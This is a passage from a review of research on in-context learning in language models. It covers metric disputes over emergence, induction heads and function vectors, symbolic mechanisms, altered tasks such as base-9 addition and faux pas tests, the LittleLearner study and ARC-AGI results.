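The same arithmetic underlies part of the dispute over metrics. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the wrong tokens in each answer, and reported smooth progress where accuracy had jumped. Berti and colleagues object that this can reward bad arithmetic. If the answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, a model that writes 2724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. Partial credit may reasonably measure the underlying skill, but someone who needs correct sums still has to know when whole answers will be right.

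Another approach is to sample many answers to detect very low success rates. Hu and others did this with models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, in work that Berti and colleagues review. In the imaginary example, a thousand attempts at a reliability of 0.70 would produce about 28 successes on the 10-step task, enough to show that the model could sometimes complete it. The 30-step task would take about 44,000 attempts to produce one success on average.

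Finer measurement does not always remove the jumps. A survey by Berti and colleagues reports that Du and others compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters using the probabilities they gave to answers, and still found sudden improvement on two exams. Chance in training may also cause jumps. The same survey describes experiments by Zhao and others (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, with different random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The proportion of successes rose smoothly with size, even though a single run at each size could show a sudden jump.

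If large language models behave in the same way, even a perfect forecast would sometimes give only the probability that a model will acquire an ability. Developers usually train a model of the largest size only once, so they could know that it had a 60% chance of acquiring the ability but not whether it would.

Forecasts of broad performance have been more accurate. Berti and colleagues cite work by Ye and others in which a predictor trained on past results explained over 95% of the variation in BIG-Bench scores. It did worse on new combinations of models and tasks, and emergent tasks were harder to predict. OpenAI reported that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, but that certain abilities remained unpredictable. In both cases, the relocation objection concerns the abilities that were hard to predict.

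### How much of the objection survives

Small models can learn in context, which refutes the simplest form of the objection, that only large models can. A 350-million-parameter GPT-3 can recognise a task from eight examples, a 410-million-parameter Pythia can continue a random sequence, and a 200-million-parameter forecasting model can infer rules about bits.

A narrower claim, that only large models can learn new links between inputs and labels, especially links that contradict what they know, has better support. PaLM needed 540 billion parameters to learn meaningless labels on the inference task. To refute this claim, Lu and colleagues could measure the probability of the correct label on thousands of questions, across many model sizes and several training runs. If that probability rose steadily from the smallest models upwards, and a curve fitted to the small models predicted the results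 for the large ones, task learning would be predictable even where accuracy appears to jump. The published experiments do not include such a test.

The strongest form of the objection is that, even if in-context learning improves smoothly, we can't predict from that improvement alone which tasks it will unlock, as the ten-step example shows. To test whether such predictions are possible, researchers would have to publish forecasts for many individual tasks before training a larger model, including tasks they expected it still to fail, and then count how often they were wrong. Snell and colleagues' finetuning method comes closest, but its range is short, and it needs a task that someone has already chosen and training data for that task. Forecasts would also leave out any task that nobody thought to test.

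## How in-context learning forms in small transformers and inside large ones

Calling a model's new abilities "just in-context learning" makes them less impressive only if in-context learning is limited, for example to looking up tasks the model already stores. If a model can also work out an unfamiliar rule from a prompt and apply it to new material, then in-context learning includes much of what people mean by reasoning. Researchers can seldom tell which of these a model is doing from its answers alone, so they have trained small models on artificial tasks whose data they fully control, and have looked inside larger models for the components that produce in-context learning.

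GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward block then transforms each token's numbers separately. Researchers study what a head does by disabling it, or by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and measuring how the model's answer changes.

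### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism for in-context learning completes a repeated pattern. If the prompt contains [A][B] and later [A] again, it predicts [B]. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers do this together. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token:

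1. A head in an early layer copies into each token a record of the token before it. "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, the induction head, compares "Mrs" with these records and finds a match at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises its probability as the next word.

The procedure works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it is a small algorithm rather than a table of stored phrases. It can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions before and after induction heads formed, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Afterwards, the models were better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses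 of "Mrs".

Induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in every model with at least two layers. During the same period, the models became much better at using a long context. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gave the right token one and a half times as much probability at the later position. A one-layer model, which cannot combine heads from two layers, showed little improvement until the researchers changed its design so that a single layer could form an induction head.

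In small models without feedforward blocks, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of this benefit. Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser version of the mechanism, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence was only correlational, because they did not disable heads in their full-scale models.

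Their measure was about 0.4 for models of many different sizes, even though few-shot scores generally rise with size. A model can evidently use a long text well without being good at learning a task from examples.

### Recognising a source or counting from the prompt

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that small transformers can learn in context in two quite different ways. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them. The network had to predict the next state in a sequence without being told which chain produced it.

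Suppose the sequence so far is "a b a c a b a". State b has followed state a twice and state c has followed it once, so a network that counts gives b a probability of two thirds. A network that has stored the chains from its training might instead recognise the sequence as coming from a chain that moves from a to b 90% of the time, and give b a probability of 90%. Recognition needs a shorter sequence to predict well but, unlike counting, it works only on chains that were in the training data.

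The number of chains in the training data determined which method the network used.

| Chains in the training data | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It stores the chains and recognises which one it is given. It fails on new chains. |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It first learns to count and can handle new chains. With more training it goes over to storing the chains and loses that ability. |
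| More than about 7,000 | It counts, apparently for as long as training continues. |

The upper boundary is an extrapolation, and a second method put it at about 5,000. In the middle range, the ability to handle new chains is temporary. Singh and others described this kind of transience in 2023, and Gibson and colleagues interpret it as overfitting to the training data.

The two methods also use different circuits. For counting, the network forms a version of the induction head that averages over all the earlier matches. For recognition, it encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the encodings over the whole sequence into a single list of numbers, and uses this "task vector" to retrieve the right chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced a sequence's task vector with one from a different chain, the network's predictions followed that chain.

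This resembles the distinction Pan and colleagues drew between recognising a known task and learning a new one. A single small design can do either, and its size does not determine which. Gibson and colleagues cite earlier papers, including ones by Chan and others (2022) and Raventós and others (2023), as showing that in-context learning depends on the scale and diversity of the training data. According to *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026), a hardware study that uses a related classification task, three features of the data favour in-context learning by making memorisation harder: more classes, more noise, and more "burstiness", meaning that a class in a prompt tends to appear there several times.

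The lower boundary, at about 94 chains, seems to depend on how fast the network learns to generalise relative to how fast it memorises. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had argued that a network generalises when its generalising circuit learns faster than its memorising one, and not because it lacks room to memorise. Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the speeds. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the number of chains at which the network began to generalise. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which made memorising faster, raised that number about tenfold. The upper boundary probably does depend on how many chains the network can store.

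Chance mattered near the boundary. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting points. Some networks formed an induction head fairly early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps. The small models trained on counting and addition also differed only in their random starting points. A developer who understood the race would still need to know the number of distinct tasks in the training data, which nobody knows for web text.

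A network with a task vector may be doing more than retrieving something it has stored. Gibson and colleagues also trained a simplified network that could form a task vector but not an induction head. When trained on enough chains and given a large enough vector, it learned to read the probabilities from the vector and predicted new chains well. So finding a task vector in a language model doesn't show whether the model has recognised an old task or inferred a new one.

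### Function vectors in language models

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and others found something like a task vector. They gave a model many prompts with examples of one task, such as naming a country's capital, and averaged the outputs of a few attention heads. They called the sum of these averages a "function vector". Adding it to the model's computation made the model perform the task on a prompt with no useful examples. Only some of these heads were induction heads.

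Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled up to a fifth of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, especially in the larger models.

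Earlier studies had found that disabling induction heads also hurts few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt traced most of this effect to heads that behave partly like induction heads and partly like function-vector heads. When they left the strongest function-vector heads in place, disabling induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. The two studies were largely explaining different things, though both called them in-context learning.

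Both kinds of head matter about equally in the smallest model, so the mechanism behind few-shot learning changes as models grow. Studying only that model would lead someone to overestimate the role of induction heads in the larger ones. This makes it harder to predict how in-context learning will develop, even if few-shot scores rise smoothly on average.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of the 143,000 in training. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and grew stronger until training ended. Many of them had first behaved like induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn function-vector heads, though some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

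Function vectors fit part of Lu and colleagues' theory well. A vector for "name the capital" specifies the task, and the model still has to recall the capital from memory. For a task such as multiplication, however, neither function vectors nor implicit in-context learning explains how the model calculates the answer.

Even a simple answer can involve more than one mechanism. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on several number sequences cut into pieces and shuffled together. Each sequence followed its own rule, and a label marked the places where it resumed. To predict the first item after a label, the model had to recall which sequence the label belonged to. To predict the second, it could work out the sequence from the first item.

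The model learned to continue a sequence well before it learned to restart one, and separate circuits handled the two abilities. Daniels and colleagues then examined saved versions of the language model OLMo on a translation task. OLMo could also produce the second token of an answer earlier in training than the first.

### Rules about abstract symbols

A more demanding kind of in-context learning requires a rule that does not depend on the particular words. Given "dog cat dog; pen cup", a model that has grasped the pattern should continue with "pen". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied rules of this kind in Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and identified three stages:

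- In early layers, some heads convert tokens into abstract variables according to how the tokens are related. The first example becomes A, B, A.
- In middle layers, other heads apply induction to the variables and predict that A comes next.
- In late layers, a third group of heads retrieves the token that A now stands for, which is "pen".

This is in-context learning by Lu and colleagues' definition, since the rule comes from an example in the prompt. Yang and colleagues call it abstract reasoning, because the model operates on variables and then fills in their values. Both descriptions can be true of the same heads. If they are, showing that an ability comes from in-context learning does not rule out reasoning, and the mechanism claim is much weaker.

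*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) studies transformers trained from scratch on problems with the pattern ABA or ABB. To test for a symbolic mechanism, the researchers changed the model's internal activity at the third token of the example from the average for one pattern to the average for the other. A model that represents the pattern abstractly should then give the answer that the other pattern requires. They call the share of problems on which this happens the flip rate.

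| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens, 2 rules | Close to 100% |

The models trained on 200 examples failed on new problems. The models with 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems correctly but showed almost no sign of a symbolic mechanism. They used a shortcut based on how often tokens appear in each role, so correct answers alone could not have shown which method a model was using. After much longer training, the flip rate rose sharply in these models too.

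Li and Webb made some tokens always play the same role in training, then swapped the roles in the test. Models trained entirely on such tokens failed when the vocabulary was small, but models with a larger vocabulary still applied the rule.

All the transformers in the comparisons of training data used the settings of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. More varied data produced the symbolic mechanism with no added layers or heads. Networks made only of feedforward layers, which have no attention, showed the same signs of this mechanism. Larger language models usually train on more data too, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the data.

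In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary language, in which the model had to name a concept from a description, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite". The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right 75% of the time after one example and 88% of the time after 24. From the middle layers onwards, the relations between concepts in the model's internal activity stayed much the same from layer to layer. These relations also became more alike across different sets of examples as the sets grew larger.

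Xu and colleagues conclude from their interventions that the model uses this structure to reach its answers and does not rely on surface patterns alone. Lu and colleagues could accept that, since matching a description to a word depends heavily on command of language. The ABA problems are harder for them to explain by command of language, because the rule holds for arbitrary tokens.

### Whether examples and instructions use the same heads

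Earlier comparisons tested the mechanism claim by checking how far the abilities of base and tuned models overlapped. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked inside models for a process that examples and instructions share. They extended the function-vector method to instructions to compare the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" with a list of countries and their capitals.

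The comparison covered about 50 simple tasks, mainly in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each model, Davidson and colleagues found the 20 attention heads that contributed most when the prompt contained examples and the 20 that contributed most when it contained an instruction. The two sets shared 7 heads in the smaller model and 4 in the larger one. The overlap is real, since two unrelated sets would share less than one head on average, but most of the important heads mattered for only one kind of prompt.

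In the best models, adding vectors taken from instructions to the computation raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%. In most models, adding the instruction vector and the example vector together helped more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much, which weakens this evidence.

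The comparison of base and tuned models bears most directly on implicit in-context learning. If tuning taught a model to convert instructions into the form that in-context learning requires, the model should rely more on the example heads when following instructions after tuning. But the number of shared heads did not change. Davidson and colleagues conclude that tuning seems to add another way of inferring the task while leaving the example-based way largely unchanged.

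A defender of the mechanism claim could reasonably reply that function-vector heads identify which task to do, and that a model might carry out the task the same way however it was identified. Some of the results support this. The shared heads tended to lie in later layers, where examples and instructions also produced more similar activity. This is roughly what we would expect if a conversion in the early layers were followed by a common process. But this claim is weaker than the original, because the common process need not be in-context learning. It could be whatever the base model uses to recall a capital or add two numbers.

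Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. Three base models then performed nearly as well as the tuned models with the same vectors, while the Llama 3.2 base models did not improve or got slightly worse. Where this worked, the base model could already do the task once the vector specified it. This supports the view that tuning gives access to existing abilities, at least for tasks this simple.

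The study's method may have missed a shared representation, and the study did not include long problems or models above 8 billion parameters. Still, it is evidence against the strict form of the mechanism claim, which holds that models process instructions and examples through the same mechanism from the start.

### When in-context learning collapses

If later abilities depend on in-context learning, damaging it should prevent them from appearing. Elhady and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained Llama 2 further on Basque, with and without some English text. To measure in-context learning separately from knowledge of Basque, they built a test called Copain, in which the model must infer a rule from examples that contain no words. After "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", it should complete "19, 81, 88:" with 88.

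Without English in the training data, the Copain score fell to nearly zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. The difference in Basque test scores became clear only around step 3,000. Other training methods also affected the results.

| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Error in predicting Basque text (perplexity) | Basque tests (guessing earns 26%) | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 23.6 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
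| Basque and English | 3.4 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Basque, with English only in the first tenth of training | 3.1 | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Basque only | 3.6 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Basque only, with weights averaged over time | 3.0 | 34.9% | 42.7% |
| Basque only, with low-rank updates | 3.7 | 28.0% | 39.6% |

Berti and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the collapse of in-context learning prevents the later abilities from emerging. This is consistent with the order of events and with the finding that the two methods that preserved in-context learning also raised the Basque scores. English text is not essential, since weight averaging worked without it.

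The last row shows that keeping in-context learning is not enough, since low-rank updates preserved most of the Copain score but barely changed the Basque scores. Elhady and colleagues suggest that limiting weight changes so tightly prevents the model from learning the language properly. Similarly, in Arabic, averaging the weights gave a Copain score 10 points higher than adding English did, but a slightly lower score on the Arabic tests.

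The evidence that in-context learning is necessary is also weaker than the table suggests. The researchers changed the training data rather than damaging in-context learning directly. By step 1,000, the model's weights had moved 15 times as far from their original values without English as with it. A change that large could have harmed in-context learning and other abilities at the same time. Most of the Basque tests also put five solved examples in the prompt, so a model that could no longer use examples would do badly even on questions whose answers it knew. The results show, as expected, that few-shot scores depend on in-context learning, but not that the underlying knowledge failed to form.

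The Copain scores suggest that the damage was quite basic. The model trained only on Basque scored 20.1%, while picking a random item from each list would score about 31%, so the model must often have failed even to answer with an item from the list. A cleaner experiment would keep the training data the same, disable the function-vector heads throughout training, and then test the model's knowledge with and without examples.

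### From toy models to frontier models

Toy models show that a small network trained only to predict the next item can learn a procedure that works on sequences from new sources, or on symbols in unfamiliar roles. Next-token prediction can therefore produce more than memorised patterns. Toy models also let researchers vary one property of the data while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do with a frontier model's training text.

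Small transformers are a poor guide to which mechanism a large model will use. On the same kind of problem, Li and Webb's transformers developed only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues had found in Llama 3. In place of the other two, they gradually rotated the internal representation of the two query tokens until the right one could become the output.

Numerical predictions from toy models can also disagree. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal task and found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. In the simplest version of Gibson and colleagues' theory, this time grows as the length divided by its logarithm. Doubling the context from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens quadruples the time under the first formula and multiplies it by about 1.8 under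 the second. Each result may be right for its own task and training method. Gibson and colleagues warn that their theory leaves out the effects of commonly used optimisers and position encodings.

Interventions on a real language model avoid this problem, but each result is for the particular model and task tested. If disabling an attention head ruins performance, the model was relying on that head, but it may also have been relying on a head whose loss has no effect, because another part may have taken over the work. The models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and outsiders can intervene only on models whose weights they can obtain.

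In most of the experiments, the model also gives only a single short answer, often one token long. Current frontier models may write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and all of it becomes context for what they write next. A model could then apply in-context learning repeatedly to its own intermediate results. Heads that identify a task from ten examples may contribute to this process, but the experiments on capitals and Markov chains do not test how far it can go.

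## Tests on altered and unfamiliar tasks

The experiments on attention heads show that a transformer can work out a rule from its prompt, but not how far this ability extends to ordinary tasks. A model that adds correctly may be following a procedure, or it may have seen so many sums in training that it seldom needs one. To tell which, researchers change a familiar task so that what the model learned about it in training is misleading or unhelpful, then measure how much the score drops.

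### Context-directed extrapolation

Bonial and colleagues have developed the in-context learning explanation into a general account of language models, which they call context-directed extrapolation. They argue that a model extrapolates from its training priors, and that the prompt determines which priors it uses, through examples in a base model or an instruction in an instruction-tuned one.

The account falls between two more extreme views. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that only produce the likeliest next token. Bonial and colleagues reply with an idiom they invented, "winking at pringles", defined as indulging in frivolity. After one example, models correctly interpreted new uses of the phrase, even though it could not have been in their training data. The opposite view is that large models have advanced reasoning comparable to high-level human thought. In response,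 Bonial and colleagues point to simple tasks that models fail, especially altered versions of tasks they normally do well.

Researchers who argue that language models extrapolate concede that extrapolation and parroting look the same in base models, because examples in the prompt only give the model a longer text to continue. They think instruction-tuned models do show extrapolation, since these can solve some problems from an instruction alone. But a defender of the parroting view could answer that tuning has made a correct answer the most likely continuation of an instruction.

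Bonial and colleagues take their definition of reasoning from a scale that teachers use to set learning goals. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. They hold that language models reach understanding but not applying, which would also rule out the higher levels. For example, a pupil who can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar verbs understands the idea. A linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unfamiliar language, without being told which words belong together, applies it.

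The scale defines applying as "carrying out or using a procedure in a given situation". By that definition, any model that adds two numbers by carrying digits is applying a procedure. Bonial and colleagues avoid this result by also requiring the problem to be new, a condition they take from an older version of the scale. Much of the dispute is therefore about how new the problem must be.

They predict that models will apply knowledge erratically when their priors are weak or ambiguous, even if the models remember and understand reliably. They also predict that changing a prompt while keeping its meaning will affect results more than keeping its surface form while disrupting the cue that selects the prior. As worded, the second prediction seems backwards, because if prompts work by selecting priors, disrupting that cue should affect results more.

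### Addition in base 9

The best-known altered tasks come from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They changed one assumption in each of 11 tasks, so that the same kind of reasoning leads to different answers. In one, a programming language numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In another, knights and bishops swap places on the chessboard. Wu and colleagues call these counterfactual tasks and expect a model with a general method to do about as well on them as on the originals.

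Their simplest case is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 14 is 42, because 7 + 4 makes one nine with two left over. To check that a model understood the base, the researchers also asked it which number follows a given one. The table shows the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Base | Names the next number | Adds, answering directly | Adds step by step | Adds step by step after 16 worked examples |
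|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 solved every base-10 addition problem correctly but fewer than a quarter of the base-9 problems, though it could usually count in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Wu and colleagues interpret this pattern as an effect of memorization, and it fits context-directed extrapolation well. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite the base-9 result as evidence that instruction-tuned models depend on their pretraining data.

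The results in the last column are harder to explain by memory alone. Sixteen examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand test sums, so GPT-4 must have taken a procedure from them and applied it to new numbers. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in three of the bases and that further examples were helping less and less, but the gap had closed in base 8. The results also count against a strict reading of implicit in-context learning, because a tuned model that could turn any instruction into usable examples should not have improved so much when given real ones.

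Wu and colleagues find another sign of memorisation in longer sums. GPT-4's step-by-step score fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They suggest that longer sums do little harm when a model has memorised the answers. But a model that worked out each sum would show a similar difference if it were more reliable in base 10. If GPT-4 got each digit right 62% of the time in base 9, it would get about 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right, which almost exactly matches its scores. A model that gets 99% of digits right loses much less accuracy as sums get longer, whether or not it has memorised anything.

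The drop varied widely between tasks and models. Working step by step, GPT-4 fell from 73.5% to 24.8% at predicting what a program does when lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0, but only from 98.8% to 82.7% on logic problems whose premises contradict common sense. When the researchers rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees and asked where objects were, GPT-4 fell from 98% to 9%, while Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%.

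Wu and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than Bonial and colleagues do from the same results. They describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum, partly because models that do better on an ordinary task usually do better on its altered version too. They also acknowledge that some altered tasks may be harder than the originals. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. They hypothesize that people could handle such changes given enough time. Without scores for people on both versions, the size of a model's drop in performance is weak evidence about whether it is less flexible than a person.

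### Social blunders

Another test depends on what a story leaves unsaid rather than on changed rules. In a faux pas, someone says something hurtful or awkward without knowing a relevant fact. For example, a guest says they like any cake except apple pie, not knowing that the host has just baked one. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, gave 14 models a clinical test with ten faux pas stories and ten harmless ones. A model earned the point for a story only if it answered all four questions about it correctly.

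Two large versions of Flan-T5 scored highest on the faux pas stories, at 0.4. Children aged 9 to 11 had averaged 0.82 in an earlier study. Both versions scored zero on the harmless stories because, when asked what the speaker should not have said, they named something anyway. ChatGPT scored 0.3 on the faux pas stories and 0.9 on the harmless ones, so over all 20 stories it was right three times as often as either version of Flan-T5. Shapira and colleagues later found that ChatGPT did well on the harmless stories because its previous answers were in the conversation, which kept its replies consistent.

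These results are for models from early 2023, which had to answer without explanation and so could not reason in writing. A difference of 0.1 amounts to one story, and Shapira and colleagues warn that ten stories are too few to rank models. The results also depend on the scoring method. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a German version of the test on ChatGPT, gives credit for each correct answer as long as the model has noticed the faux pas. If Shapira and colleagues had scored their four questions that way, ChatGPT's 0.3 would have been between 0.45 and 0.53.

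Bonial and colleagues contrast the models' failures on faux pas stories with their success on the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child must say where Sally will look for it. They argue that the two tests activate different priors and that the models have no single ability to understand other minds. But children also find faux pas harder. According to Shapira and colleagues, most tests of this kind suit a mental age of 4 to 6, while the faux pas test is for ages 7 to 11. A single ability that improves slowly would therefore produce the same pattern of success and failure.

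A high score from a current model would not settle the question either, because the model may have been trained on the stories and their answers. The test dates from 1999, and Shapira and colleagues put their annotated data online. A useful repeat would need new stories, with harmless versions that differ by a single detail, such as a host who has baked a cheesecake.

### Newer evidence from altered tasks

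Some later models still rely on familiar facts when a prompt contradicts them. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose rules conflict with such facts. On these problems, the score of the model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and that of the model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The larger model scored higher both with and without the conflict, but it was no more robust, since each model lost about 45% of its score. In their written reasoning, the models repeated the familiar fact instead of applying the new rule. Both models are small by current standards, so these results don't show whether the largest models fail in the same way.

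Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reached the opposite conclusion in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). Earlier researchers had found that language models did badly on letter puzzles such as "if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order. Webb and colleagues argued that the models could identify the analogy but could not reliably count positions in the new alphabet. GPT-4 did well on the altered puzzles when it could write and run code to do the counting.

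This is a good reason not to treat every failure on an altered task as a failure to generalise. Base-9 addition may be similar, because a model that knows the method can still make carrying errors. However, the code does not explain everything, because GPT-4 still had to recognise what changed between one string and the next and decide what to compute. Bonial and colleagues can still set the result aside, because they restrict their account to text-only models and exclude agents, tools and hybrid systems.

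### A model that never saw algebra

A persistent weakness of altered tasks is that nobody knows what the training data contained, and base-9 sums and rotated maps appear on the web. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) controlled the data instead. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to material for American elementary schools, up to grade 5, and trained a 5-billion-parameter model on it from scratch. They also trained a control model of the same design on unfiltered pages.

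The filter seems to have worked. It let through 2.48% of a separate collection of 6,000 passages above grade 5, and the researchers found advanced concepts in only three passages. LittleLearner explained gravity correctly in simple words, but described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces".

Li and colleagues then tested whether examples in the prompt could get the model to do mathematics it had never been trained on. They used a version that had also received some training on answering questions, and put three examples in each prompt.

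| Examples in the prompt | Problems up to grade 5 | Problems above grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions in equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers without working | 9.2% | 0.2% |

Neither the best examples nor short explanations of the method improved results on the untaught problems. The models did not seem to have a hidden ability to solve them, since drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem brought almost no gains after about the first hundred. Among models trained at three sizes, from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters, larger models did better on the taught material and somewhat better in grades 6 and 7, where the problems resemble earlier arithmetic. Size had essentially no effect in grade 8.

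This is some of the cleanest evidence for the view that pretraining limits what a model can do, and it fits Huang and colleagues' finding that no prompt can elicit what a model has never learned. But the examples hardly helped with taught problems either, adding 2.8 points, so LittleLearner may be poor at learning from examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in-context learning may be weaker at this size than in the largest models. They also say they wrote the solutions for 43 elementary-school topics, so it is unclear whether the harder problems came with examples of the same kind. If they did not, the model had to generalize from easier problems, which even a good learner could not be expected to do.

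The bottom two rows show how strongly examples control the form of an answer. When the examples left out the working, the model stopped writing out its own. Its score on problems it could otherwise solve fell by almost three quarters, so that row alone greatly understates the model's ability.

### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, a series of tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is the hardest case for the in-context learning explanation. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering one solution seldom helps with the next.

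A model that solves such a puzzle has found the rule from examples in the prompt, which is in-context learning by definition. Most people would also call it reasoning, which the designers meant the test to measure. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports verified ARC-AGI-1 scores of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder puzzles.

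The person who writes a grid puzzle chooses grids that follow one rule but does not state it, and the whole difficulty is finding that rule. This makes it hard to maintain Bonial and colleagues' view that whoever writes the examples is the one applying knowledge. The solver is in much the same position as the linguist in their own illustration, who also has to discover what a set of examples has in common. If the linguist is applying knowledge, it is not obvious why a model that finds the rule behind three pairs of grids is only understanding it.

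They have a better reply: this type of puzzle may no longer be unfamiliar, even if the test questions are new. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and a developer can generate any number of similar puzzles for practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed how much such preparation can affect a comparison between models.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, removes the worked examples. It places the solver in a small game-like environment without instructions, where it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all the environments. At release, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* as revised in April. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

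The ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Each score used a different harness, the software that passes the environment to the model and the model's actions back. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and gives the figure to compare with other models. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The Foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

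The same model got both scores, so the 37-point difference came from how the software handled the context. This is consistent with Bonial and colleagues' view that context matters enormously. It also shows the risk of inferring a model's limits from one setup, since someone who saw only the Standard score might have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond Astra's ability.

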